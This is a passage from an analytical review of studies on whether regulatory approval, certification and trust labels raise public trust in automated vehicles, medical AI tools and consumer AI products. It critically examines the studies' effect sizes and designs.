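The signal raised trust in the regulator in both parties, but the increase was more than four times as large among Republicans as among Democrats. The researchers had predicted this. A sensible rule suggests that the agency is doing its job, and Republicans usually trust federal agencies less, so their trust had more room to rise. Democrats tend to want stronger oversight than any one rule provides.

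But the same signal lowered Democrats' trust in the technology. The researchers compare it to the sign on a learner's car, which warns other drivers to be careful and so implies that the driver may not be very good. Democrats started with more confidence in the technology, so the warning lowered their trust more. Many Republicans already doubted the technology, so the warning was nothing new to them. Among Democrats, the gain in one kind of trust roughly offset the loss in the other, and acceptance did not clearly change. Republicans had almost no loss to offset the gain, and their acceptance rose by more than half a point.

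That explanation is plausible, and the researchers committed to it before looking at the results, but the experiment varied the rules, not people's reasons for reacting to them. The researchers also tested a rule that would limit self-driving to daytime, and its effects were similar to the signal's. The two rules have little in common except that NHTSA imposes both and both suggest the technology has weaknesses. Republicans may have been responding to the regulator taking charge, largely regardless of what it required.

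The driver's certificate raised trust in other drivers by 0.333, as one would expect of a certificate for drivers. It had no clear effect on Democrats' trust in NHTSA but a sizeable one on Republicans'. Acceptance rose by 0.385 among Republicans and 0.145 among Democrats, though the increase among Democrats was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.096).

There is only weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the certificate increased acceptance more among Republicans. The gap between the parties is 0.24, and judging from the reported significance levels, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in seven even if both parties reacted identically. The evidence is much stronger for the party difference in how the signal affected acceptance (0.653).

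Requiring both the signal and the certificate increased acceptance across the whole population more than requiring either alone. None of the effects is very large. An effect of 0.385 on a five-point comfort scale is well under half the distance between adjacent answers. The differences by party may also change over time, since people's trust in government often depends on which party is in power.

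### Describing the car and its maker

Scharowski suggests that a certification label works mainly as a cue to integrity, which implies that people care about the integrity of a car or a carmaker. Four studies published together in 2022, with 3,937 US participants in total, provide some evidence that they do.

In one survey of 1,691 people, respondents who thought an automated vehicle would "do the right thing" and have good intentions were more willing to use one, even after the researchers controlled for how capable they thought it was. Respondents' views of the manufacturer's integrity made no difference once the researchers accounted for their other answers. When the researchers asked 853 other people the same questions about aeroplanes, respondents' views of the plane's integrity did not predict their willingness to fly. The researchers suggest that people treat an unfamiliar machine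 that makes its own decisions a little like a person.

The last of the four studies was a randomised experiment with 938 people. Each read one of eight messages describing an automated vehicle or its manufacturer as high or low in integrity (caring about passenger safety, being open, acting in the public interest) and as high or low in competence. High-integrity messages raised support for policies favourable to automated vehicles from 3.77 to 4.02 on a six-point scale, and intention to use the vehicles from 4.34 to 4.76 on a seven-point scale. The effect was about the same whether the message described the vehicle or the manufacturer.

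Describing the car as competent raised policy support by 0.45 points and intention to use it by 0.60. Describing the manufacturer as competent made differences of 0.12 and 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. Many approvals that regulators now issue or propose rely heavily on the manufacturer's safety management and documents. The messages named no issuer, so these results may not carry over to certificates. If they do, a certificate about how the car drives should persuade more people than one about how the company is run.

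The experiment probably overstates the effect of a certificate. It compared a favourable message with an unfavourable one, so people in the low-integrity groups read that the car or the company did not care about safety. No company would publish that. The realistic alternative to a certificate is no message at all, so the effect is likely to be smaller. The participants were also young (the median age was 30) and mostly liberal, and they took part online in spring 2020.

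A label alone had even less effect. For *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy ran an online experiment with 478 people in June 2024. Participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then judged three short scenarios involving AI that assists with driving and filled in a standard questionnaire on accepting new technology. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to trust a machine, and the researchers wanted to know whether the choice of word changes what ordinary people think.

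Calling the system trustworthy rather than reliable mostly did not change people's responses. On a five-point scale, their confidence in driving with the system averaged 3.42 when the text called it trustworthy and 3.50 when the text called it reliable. How much they blamed the AI for a bad outcome, or held it accountable, barely changed. The overall acceptance score, intention to use the technology, and belief that it was competent did not differ. With a sample this size, a difference in confidence of more than about a fifth of a point would probably have shown up.

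The word "trustworthy" did score higher on two of the eight questionnaire items. People were more likely to say that learning to use the technology would be easy (p = 0.048) and that it cares about our well-being (p = 0.003). Testing eight items gives roughly a one in three chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent, and the first result would not remain significant after correcting for this. The second would, but Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that participants may have been repeating what they had just read, since the text on trustworthy AI had told them that such AI should care about ethical norms.

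This experiment shows that people can form a more favorable impression of a machine without becoming more willing to use it. It cannot show whether either word is better than no label, because every participant saw a labeled system. No certifying body backed the words, and who issues the label matters a great deal for other AI products.

### Meeting federal requirements

Of the messages researchers have tested, the closest to "this car passed" comes from a RAND survey of April 2020. *Age Differences in the Influence of the Source and Content* (Best, Fraade-Blanar and Blumenthal) analyses answers from 2,155 members of RAND's standing panel of US adults. Each respondent saw 20 invented situations. In each, eight sources either gave a verdict on whether automated vehicles were safe, from two red thumbs down to two green thumbs up, or gave no information. One source was whether the vehicles had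 met federal safety requirements, and others included official statements from the federal government, state and local government, and the companies. The respondent then rated the vehicles' safety from 0 to 100.

The verdicts conflicted in 18 of the 20 situations, so the researchers could estimate how strongly each source influenced the rating while holding the other seven constant. Four sources had a clear influence: state and local government statements, federal government statements, the vehicles' crash rates, and their near-miss rates. Blumenthal, *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, a set of slides on the same survey, ranks meeting federal requirements fifth of the eight sources in influence and the companies' own statements last.

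The company's weak effect agrees with Koester and Salge's result. The weak effect of federal requirements is more surprising, because a declaration by the federal government had a larger effect. Perhaps "met the requirements" sounds like a minimum that every car on the road already meets, which is nearly true in the United States, while an official declaration sounds like a judgement that these particular vehicles are safe. If so, officials who say that a car is safe will reassure more people than a certificate of compliance will, even though the certificate may be more accurate.

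The ranking is not precise. Eighteen situations are not many for separating the influence of eight sources. The order also changes with the analysis, with crash rates first in the slides and state and local government first in the later article. The respondents averaged 58 years old, older than the population, and only 123 were between 18 and 34. The article's weights partly correct for this. Younger respondents gave more credit to favourable statements from the companies. Uber's self-driving division paid for the data collection, and two of the three researchers now work for or advise Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, though neither did at the time.

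### Why wanting rules is different from trusting because of them

Polls on automated vehicles regularly find large majorities in favour of stronger rules. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of people in three Texas cities by the group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States. Only 36% in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered the vehicles safe. Between 80% and 83% wanted companies to report every collision to the government, and between 72% and 79% wanted mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. In an earlier national survey covered by WardsAuto, 72% supported "vision tests" to check that the vehicles can identify people and objects on the road, and 64% said minimum government safety requirements could ease their concerns.

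The polls do not show that stronger rules would make people trust automated vehicles. People may want rules for reasons other than feeling safer themselves. Someone who wants companies to report every collision may hope the reports will expose a dangerous company, and may trust the industry less after reading them. Others may want fines because they think companies should pay for the harm they do.

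People also seem to want rules whether or not they trust the cars. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) surveyed people about autonomous taxis that are already in full operation. About 66% trusted the technology to be reliable and stable, well above the share of Texans who thought the vehicles safe, although the questions differed. These respondents, too, strongly supported government regulation. Within Texas, Austin had the largest share of people who considered automated vehicles safe and the largest share (73%) who said Tesla should not be operating its taxi service. If people want rules regardless of whether they trust the technology, their support for rules cannot show how rules affect trust.

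A Texas law passed in 2025 requires companies to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before putting automated vehicles into service. Companies get it largely by certifying in writing that the vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device and insurance, and can bring themselves to a safe state if the system fails. The low safety ratings show that a state can authorise these vehicles while most people in its big cities still think them unsafe. The ratings do not prove that authorisation fails to reassure people, since many respondents had probably never heard of it.

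The WardsAuto figure of 64% is more relevant to whether rules reduce worry, but it reflects people's forecasts of their own feelings about unspecified requirements, and "could ease" is a weak claim. The RAND survey gives a reason to doubt such forecasts, because people's stated preferences among the eight sources did not reliably match the sources' influence on their safety ratings. When asked to rank the sources by preference, people put federal vehicle requirements third, the federal government's position fifth, and the position of state and local government sixth. In Blumenthal's comparison of actual influence on the ratings, the positions of state and federal government came second and third, and federal requirements came fifth.

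Groups that want tighter regulation often commission these polls, and the questions tend to omit tradeoffs such as higher fares or a later launch. AI Online quotes Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calling the results of a 2026 poll "a clear mandate to act". That may be a fair reading of what voters want, but it doesn't establish whether action would change anyone's trust.

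Conjoint experiments can account for trade-offs, because respondents have to give something up to get what they prefer. In *Multidimensional Preferences for Regulating Self-Driving Cars*, Hemesath and Tepe asked 1,188 Americans, 1,135 Japanese and 1,174 Germans to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory systems. The systems varied in who approves the cars, how strict the safety standards are, who is liable for accidents, whom the car should protect first, how it handles data, and whether a human must supervise it. Respondents in Japan and Germany preferred that a public authority oversee approval, while Americans most preferred an independent body of experts. These findings are useful for deciding who should issue certificates, but people may not trust the issuer they prefer.

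Hemesath and Tepe (2024) expected political beliefs, attitudes to technology and national culture to shape these choices, but party mattered only slightly. This is compatible with the large party differences in the experiment on signals and driver's certificates, because Republicans and Democrats can choose much the same rules and still differ in how much a rule changes their opinion of the regulator.

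In all three countries, people strongly preferred stricter safety standards and permanent human supervision of the cars. A government that followed these preferences would ban driverless taxis. People might well feel more comfortable on the roads after that, but not because certification had made them trust driverless cars.

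## How approval and certification affect patients' trust in medical AI

Researchers have tested the effect of official approval more directly for medical AI than for vehicles. They showed people hypothetical medical visits and device labels, randomly varied whether the AI had approval, and measured people's choices and trust. Approval helped in both of the main experiments, but how much it helped depended on what else people knew about the AI and on whether the researchers asked about trust, doubts or willingness to use it.

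### An invented visit for a rash

Bracic and colleagues ran the larger experiment, which they had preregistered, in December 2024. Their 3,000 respondents imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a nearby medical facility where a booth would photograph it and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of such visits, for a total of 36,000 visits across the experiment. In each pair they picked the visit they would prefer, explained the choice in a sentence, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust each diagnosis.

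Every visit involved AI and cost the same, and six other features varied at random. Three were certificates or approvals, one each from the FDA, the local hospital, and the Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital group. The Mayo Clinic represented the national "assurance laboratories" that some people have proposed, where developers would send their AI for independent testing.

The table shows each feature's average marginal component effect. The percentages are calculated from those effects, assuming respondents saw each version of a feature equally often.

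| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on choice | Chosen without it | Chosen with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner (GP) | 0.325 | 31% | 63% |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a GP | 0.248 | 31% | 56% |
| AI about as good as a GP | AI worse than a GP | 0.191 | 31% | 50% |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 0.184 | 41% | 59% |
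| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 0.119 | 46% | 58% |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 0.111 | 44% | 56% |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 0.111 | 44% | 56% |
| Local hospital certification | No local hospital certification | 0.078 | 46% | 54% |

### What an effect of 0.111 means

Respondents had to pick one visit from every pair, so they chose half of all the visits they saw. Half of the visits had FDA approval. If people chose approved visits 11.1 percentage points more often than the others, they must have chosen about 56% of the approved visits and 44% of the others.

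These differences are in percentage points, although Bracic and colleagues describe a clinician's presence as making people "18.4%" more likely to choose a visit. A rise from 41% to 59% is a relative increase of about 45%.

The 56% also understates the effect of approval when only one of the two visits has it. If the computer set the features of the two visits independently, then in half of the pairs both visits had FDA approval or neither did, so approval could not affect the choice. In the other half, people must have chosen the approved visit about 61% of the time, because 50% in one half and 61% in the other average to about 56%.

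That 61% is an average, so it doesn't show what share of people care about approval. It could arise if 22 people in 100 always took the approved visit and the other 78 ignored approval and split evenly, or if everyone leaned slightly towards approval. In the first case, a clinic that used unapproved software would lose about a fifth of its patients to an approved rival. In the second, it could win back any one patient with some small advantage, such as a shorter wait.

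Respondents couldn't refuse AI, but the trust ratings partly make up for that because a sceptic could give both visits a 1. The effects on those ratings closely followed the effects on choice, which suggests that approval raised trust and didn't just help respondents pick the less bad option.

### Why performance looks three times as important as approval

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance above specialist level was nearly three times as important as FDA approval (0.325 against 0.111). That ratio depends on the baseline, because the 0.325 is the difference between the best software in the experiment and the worst, which performed worse than a GP and which few hospitals would knowingly buy.

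If a hospital instead already has software as good as a GP, replacing it with software better than a specialist adds 0.134 (0.325 − 0.191), only slightly more than FDA approval adds. Going from GP level to specialist level adds 0.057, about half as much as approval. So approval matters a lot compared with the improvements a developer of decent software could realistically make, but not very much compared with the difference between bad and excellent software.

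The same problem affects other choice experiments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 of them in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*. In one Chinese experiment they cite, diagnostic accuracy varied from 60% to 100% but waiting time only from 0 to 30 minutes. A feature that varies over a narrow range tends to look unimportant. Even so, performance probably does matter most to people, since effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI that the experiments covered. Only three of the 28 experiments included any feature from the reviewers' "governance" category, which covers regulatory approval. That leaves little to compare with the results for approval in the rash experiment, which was not part of the review.

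However, 0.111 may be too low. Respondents always knew how well the AI performed, and some visits combined FDA approval with software worse than a GP, so approval could add only reassurance beyond the stated performance. Real patients rarely know how well the software performs. If they learn that the FDA has approved it, they may reasonably infer that it works, and that inference could add much more than 0.111.

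### Which certificate, and whether a doctor is there

Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a respected private institution, persuaded people as well as FDA approval did, at least when the condition was a rash. The estimated difference was zero, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points.

Local hospital certification had about a third less effect, yet a local check is the only one of the three that can show whether the software works on that hospital's own patients. Such a check revealed the sepsis tool's problems at the University of Michigan. Respondents may have given less credit to an unnamed hospital than to two famous institutions, or they may not have known that software can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

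The three effects add up to 0.300, nearly as much as the difference between the best and worst software, but Bracic and colleagues warn that their design does not allow them to evaluate combinations. Someone already reassured by the FDA may not trust the software much more after a second or third certificate.

A clinician's presence mattered more to patients than any single certificate, and about as much as the AI performing at GP level rather than below it. When people explained their first choice, 26% mentioned performance and 23% mentioned the clinician. In the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warns that health systems should not assume clinicians will always have the time, training or skill to check the AI at each visit. A doctor's presence may therefore reassure patients without making the diagnosis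 much safer, and a certificate can have the same weakness.

### Telling people about skewed training data

For some visits, respondents read that developers had trained the AI on a dataset that was "disproportionately white, male, and wealthy". Many medical datasets fit this description, and it matters for a rash because skin-diagnosis software can be less accurate on some skin tones. Yet respondents chose these visits about as often as visits with no information about the data. The study had enough ratings that it would very likely have detected a fall of more than about three percentage points.

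People who hear nothing about the data may already suspect that it is skewed, in which case they learn nothing new when this is disclosed. Economists would expect this of wary consumers, and it gives developers with good data a reason to disclose it. Representative data did add 0.119, slightly more than FDA approval.

Many respondents may not have seen why skewed data should worry them. Opposing preferences could also have cancelled out in the average. A wealthy white man might reasonably prefer software trained on people like him, while a Black woman might avoid it. About 62% of the sample was white.

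Requiring developers to disclose skewed data would probably not frighten patients away from AI in general. It would also do little to protect patients if those the software serves worst keep choosing it. Disclosure might still help if it leads hospitals to refuse to buy the software, or developers to use representative data so they can advertise it.

### Approval as a line on a label

The rash experiment measured choice and one kind of trust. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked more kinds of questions about approval, and the answers differed. They recruited 340 US patients through a registry of research volunteers. The study used an invented smartwatch app that warns of possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. The app's label varied in eight ways, including whether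 it mentioned regulatory approval.

In one half of the study, participants compared 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. Mentioning approval raised the chance that they chose a device as the one they trusted more by 19.3 percentage points, the largest effect of the eight. It raised the chance that they chose the device as the one they would be more likely to use by 13.3 points, the fourth-largest effect after oversight by a health care provider (17.9), information on what the AI adds to usual care (15.6) and high accuracy (14.9). The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain. The 13.3-point effect is not far from the 11.1 points in the rash experiment, although the device, sample and wording all differed.

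Technical safeguards had much less effect on trust. Testing on outside patients raised trust by only 2.8 points, although it is better evidence that software will work elsewhere than testing on the developer's own patients. Whether the company looked for faults in advance or fixed them as they arose made no detectable difference.

In the other half of the study, each participant read four labels one at a time and answered questions about each on five-point scales. This is closer to real life, since a patient usually considers one device rather than comparing two. Zhu and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. The last column of the table converts each ratio into the probability of agreeing for a person who would have had a 50% chance of agreeing without the mention of approval.

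| Response to a label that mentions approval | Odds ratio (95% interval) | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have doubts about this AI device" | 0.61 (0.48 to 0.78) | 38% |
| "I would seek a second opinion" | 0.63 (0.48 to 0.83) | 39% |
| Likely to use the device if offered it | 1.73 (1.31 to 2.30) | 63% |
| "I would trust the results from this AI device" | 1.26 (0.98 to 1.64) | 56% (no clear effect) |
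| The label gives all the information needed | 2.05 (1.60 to 2.63) | 67% |
| The label helps in deciding whether to use the device | 1.11 (0.87 to 1.43) | 53% (no clear effect) |

Approval clearly reduced doubts and made people more willing to use the device, but it did not clearly make them trust its results. High accuracy did increase that trust (odds ratio 1.48). This makes sense, because a patient learns from approval that an official body was satisfied and from the accuracy figure how often an alert is likely to be right.

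The analysis may partly explain why approval showed no clear effect on trust in the results. Zhu and colleagues adjusted for how believable and how informative each person found the label, but approval itself made the label seem more believable and more informative. If people trusted the results more because approval made the rest of the label credible, the adjustment would have removed that part of the effect. The full effect on trust could therefore be larger than 1.26, and perhaps clear.

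The results on second opinions and on having enough information deserve more attention than the researchers give them. Mentioning approval made people feel they had all the information they needed and made them less inclined to seek a second opinion, but it did not help them decide. Skipping the second opinion saves the patient time and worry if the watch is right, but it removes the check that would have caught a mistake. FDA clearance is based on a comparison with an earlier device and does not establish whether a patient can safely skip that check.

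The effect of approval also varied between people. It raised the chance of choosing to use a device by 19.9 percentage points among participants with high health literacy, compared with 5.8 among those with low health literacy. The increase was 18.7 points among people who had seen a doctor for a routine check-up in the past year, compared with 4.0 among everyone else. Some of these differences could be due to chance because there were so many subgroup comparisons, but the same two gaps appeared in the answers about trust. Approval may do least for people who have little contact with medicine, who are also the hardest for health systems to reach.

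Results from this sample probably overstate the effect of approval on trust for the same reason. About 78% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly all had health insurance, and all had volunteered for research. They had also read that their health care provider recommended the device.

### Who wants FDA approval

*Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo, 2026) examined how important approval is to people. In a 2023 survey, 982 US adults imagined that they had diabetes and that their doctor used AI to look for diabetic eye disease in images of their eyes. Of these, 658 (67%) said it was fairly or very true that FDA approval of the tool was important to them. The survey deliberately included extra Black and Hispanic respondents, so 67% is not an exact national figure.

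In the study, the more comfortable people were with the tool, with private companies making it or with their hospital making it, the more important they considered approval. This was the opposite of the study's starting idea, that people who are comfortable with a tool, or who trust its makers, would feel less need for a regulator.

People may be comfortable with the tool partly because they assume that an official body has checked it. The link could also come from how people answer surveys. Respondents rated all of these statements on the same scale, from "not at all true" to "very true", and some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which alone would make comfort and support for approval rise together. The survey had no group that read about an unapproved tool, so it can't show whether approval would make anyone more comfortable.

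Republicans were less likely than Democrats to call approval important (odds ratio 0.43). If a Democrat had a 75% chance of calling it important, an otherwise similar Republican would have about a 56% chance. Black respondents (odds ratio 0.50) and Hispanic respondents (0.57) were also less likely than white respondents to call it important.

Approval can still affect trust in these groups. In the experiment on federal rules for automated vehicles, Republicans' trust in the regulator rose more than Democrats' did. People who generally put little value on a regulator can still be reassured by something it does, while hearing about approval may not affect those who already take it for granted.

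### Where patients stop reading

Interviews can show what people think approval means, which surveys can't. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (Yoo, Stroud and colleagues, 2025), 18 people with heart-related health problems thought aloud as they clicked through two mock labels. One was for a watch app that the FDA had cleared, and the other was for an uncleared surgical tool meant to predict dangerously low blood pressure. This study and the smartwatch experiment are not independent, because several of the same researchers ran both and used the interviews to help choose what to test in the experiment.

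Nine of the 18 people said that a device's regulatory status raised or lowered their trust. The missing approval seems to have strongly affected some of them. One man said that reading about it had "taken a lot of the wind out of my sails". But the two tools also differed in what they did and who used them, so regulatory status may not be the only reason for the difference in trust.

Many participants found the term "510(k)" hard to understand. They gathered from the screen that the FDA had reviewed the device, and one woman said that it was therefore "safe and effective". She was repeating the label, which presented clearance as a sign of safety and effectiveness. So even a label that experts helped to write can lead patients to think clearance requires more than it does.

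Some participants seemed to stop evaluating the device once they reached its regulatory status, without considering, for example, how it would fit into their care. Yoo and colleagues worry that patients may take approval to mean that the training data were representative or that the device carries no risk. This fits the smartwatch experiment, in which approval made people feel fully informed and less inclined to seek a second opinion. In the interviews, a screen listing the device's limitations also won people's trust and prompted some to think of questions for their doctor. A label that showed both approval and limitations might reassure people while still prompting questions, though nobody seems to have tested that combination.

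### What patients see in real care

All of these studies showed participants a device's status. In real care patients rarely see it, as Bracic and colleagues acknowledge, and many do not know that software was involved. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), 23.5% of the patients were unsure whether doctors had used AI in their diagnosis. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (2026) surveyed 313 patients at a hospital system that serves many low-income people. Of these, 84% knew about commercial uses of AI, but only 43% had heard of AI diagnosing disease. Only 5% of those invited responded, and they probably know more about AI than those who didn't.

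Patients also seldom choose between two AI systems, because the hospital has already bought one. They choose whether to go to that hospital or, occasionally, whether to decline the AI. So an 11-point effect among people who read about approval and pick between two visits could be very small among patients in general.

Patients mostly seem to put their trust in the doctor instead. The prostate patients trusted health care institutions a good deal, were largely unfamiliar with AI, and strongly wanted a physician to stay in charge. Two polls from autumn 2026 also suggest that human oversight matters to people. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reported that only one in four Americans were comfortable with their doctor using it. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported that most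 Americans were comfortable with AI input on their care, as long as humans kept oversight. The questions and samples differed, but the explicit promise of human oversight probably explains part of the gap.

None of the 28 choice experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed compared what people said with what they later did. One obstacle, Zhu and colleagues explain, is that varying the label on a real device would mean giving some patients false information. A clinic that uses a cleared device could avoid this by telling a random half of its patients about the clearance and telling the other half only that it uses AI. Both groups would hear only true information, and the researchers could count how many people in each group declined the AI, asked questions or sought a second opinion.

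### Why clinicians trust approved tools

Doctors are in a better position than patients to know what approval covers, and they can read the studies behind a product. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* (Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues, 2022) reports an early survey of European radiologists who used BoneXpert, software on sale since 2009 that estimates the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Of the 282 users asked what was most important for trusting the software, 97 replied. Performance data and published research were chosen by 71%, regulatory compliance, such as the CE mark, by 48%, and the software's rejection of images it could not read confidently by 46%.

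The respondents were customers, 99% of whom would recommend the product, and two of the four researchers worked for the company that makes it. People who distrusted the software had presumably not bought it or had not answered. Still, the ranking fits the answers of patients in the rash experiment, who also cared most about performance. Unlike patients, radiologists can look at the evidence themselves, so they don't have to rely on approval instead.

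Even with approved software, about 60% of the radiologists still checked the X-ray for signs of disease, which the software was not built to find. Radiologists whose departments had run their own tests were less likely to rely on it completely for the rating, but with 97 respondents and several comparisons, this could be chance. Perhaps more cautious departments were also more likely to run tests.

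The American Medical Association, the largest association of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). More than 80% used AI in their work, twice the share in 2023. 88% said validation of safety and efficacy was important for helping them adopt more AI, and 86% said the same of privacy assurances. Much of their use is for summarising research and writing notes. Software of that kind often needs no FDA authorisation, so doctors may have no approval to consider.

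In an earlier AMA survey, 47% of doctors ranked more oversight by bodies such as the FDA first among five regulatory actions that would raise their trust in AI tools. But doctors also want more evidence than the FDA normally asks for. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* notes that more than 90% of physicians want detailed evidence. It contrasts this with an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, which found that only 22 had been through a randomised trial.

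Professional bodies may have more influence than the regulator. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* (2026), a survey of 756 staff, 60% said they would adopt AI if clinical guidelines endorsed it, and 25% if colleagues had used it successfully. Guidelines can cover whether doctors should use a tool and for which patients, which approval leaves open. They may also give doctors some protection if things go wrong, since even full approval can leave doctors unsure who will be blamed for a device's mistakes. Physicians in the 2026 AMA survey named clear rules on liability as a top regulatory priority, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA*.

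*Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that physicians' use of AI had surged during the year, including for clinical decisions, even though many worried about its accuracy. If doctors use tools they doubt, a rise in use after an approval is weak evidence that the approval made them trust the tool.

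## How labels on AI products work and why the issuer matters

Many AI products, such as shopping assistants and investment apps, can often go on sale without review by a body like the FDA or anyone else outside the company. For such products, governments and private groups have proposed trust marks, which are visible seals or labels showing the public that somebody has certified the product as trustworthy. Researchers have tested several of these labels since 2023. Some found clear gains in trust, and others found none on average.

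### Experiments in which a label raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested the Digital Trust Label, which companies can already apply for. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, developed the label with academics, consumer-protection experts and auditors. Outside auditors assess each applicant against 35 criteria: 12 on security, 8 on data protection, 9 on reliability and 6 on fair treatment of users. They write a report, a separate committee checks it, and the company has to fix any failings before it gets the label, which lasts three years.

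The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, chosen to match the Swiss census. Respondents considered three high-stakes uses of AI (diagnosing an illness, approving a loan, choosing whom to hire) and three low-stakes uses (guessing someone's taste in music, planning a route, comparing prices). Each person judged AI with and without the label. The label raised trust and willingness to use AI for both kinds of use, and raised them more where the stakes were high.

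The label raised trust most in the uses where a wrong answer does most harm, but its criteria have little to do with how often the answers are wrong. They seem mostly to concern how a company handles data and runs its service. Under "reliability", for example, the company has to keep the service available, which a diagnostic program could do and still miss tumours. The interviews also suggested that a label could ease people's worries about privacy, but that worries about how well the AI performs were harder to address.

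De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with labels for "trustworthy AI", a term they take from an expert group that advised the European Commission. They measured cognitive trust, a judgement that the system is competent and reliable, and affective trust, which is closer to an emotional bond with it. The label raised both. It also raised people's intention to use the AI, mainly by increasing cognitive trust. A label that listed the principles of trustworthy AI had a larger effect than one that did not. The gains held whether the stakes were high or low.

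In the first of these experiments, each person saw either a label or no label. The researchers recruited 128 participants through social media and direct messages. The participants' average age was 28, and about two-thirds lived in Germany. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, usually taken to mean half a standard deviation. If the true effect is smaller, an experiment of this size will usually miss it, and will tend to overestimate it when it does detect it. The result is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

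### Experiments in which it did not

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. They had preregistered the experiment, publicly committing to their plan before collecting data. Participants most wanted seals for verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified for every possible input, but this was also the kind of seal they understood least.

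Some of the same researchers then tested verification directly in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, which was also preregistered, 520 people in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and that an online bank had assigned them an adviser to invest as much of it as they liked. Each person saw only one adviser. One group got an automated adviser called FinBot with no information about its quality. A second learned that TÜV, a testing organisation that Germans know from car inspections, had certified FinBot. A third read that a computer-checked mathematical proof had shown that FinBot works correctly. The fourth got a certified human adviser.

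| | No information | Certified by TÜV | Mathematically proved | Certified human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average amount invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |

If anything, trust was slightly lower with a certificate. With about 130 people in each group, the data are consistent with an increase of at most about a tenth of a point. Tausch and colleagues suggest that the certificates may have affected behaviour without affecting stated trust, because the median investment was €65,000 with the proved adviser and €50,000 with the other two versions of FinBot. The evidence for this is weak because the statistical tests found no clear difference in the amounts invested. Many participants also chose round figures such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people switching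 between them can change the median a lot.

The mathematical proof made people feel they understood the adviser better, much as approval made patients in the smartwatch experiment feel fully informed.

### Traffic-light labels and the products without one

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a graded label rather than a seal that a product either has or lacks. A red, yellow or green light marked a product's trustworthiness as low, intermediate or high. The 100 participants, German speakers in Germany and Austria, first read that the light showed how far a product met seven criteria for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group.

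Each person then rated 16 invented products, half of them smart fridges that reorder groceries and half voice assistants. Every product had its own picture and brand logo, and half carried an advertising slogan. Four had no label and four had a label of each colour, in random order. The participants looked at each product for four seconds before questions appeared about how much they trusted it, accepted it and intended to use it.

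All three ratings rose as the light went from red to yellow to green. Pfeuffer reports the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. For trust it was above 10^200, so the effect is certainly there in this sample, though not necessarily large. People also said they would pay more for a product with a better light. The slogans changed nothing, and the lights did not change what people thought of the brands, though each brand appeared with a light only once before people rated it.

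People rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow light, at roughly 2.5 out of 5 for trust. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) had found the same with 102 people and labels that covered only data security and privacy. In that experiment, people rated the unlabelled products before they had heard of the labels, while the later one mixed labelled and unlabelled products together. Since the result was the same both ways, it probably doesn't depend on whether people have labelled products to compare with.

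Pfeuffer calls this a bias, which is debatable because someone who knows nothing about a product may reasonably guess that it is average. In a voluntary scheme, however, that guess is wrong because the makers decide which products go without a label.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people rate products with a red light 1, yellow 2, green 3 and no label 2. Applying costs a small fee, and each maker knows which light it would get. Applying would lower the rating of a red product and leave a yellow one's rating unchanged, so neither maker has a reason to pay the fee. Only makers who expect green apply, so shoppers never see a red or yellow light, and the graded label becomes an ordinary seal. If red and yellow products are equally common, the unlabelled products deserve an average rating of 1.5 but get 2. The red products gain the most, because they are rated 2 instead of 1.

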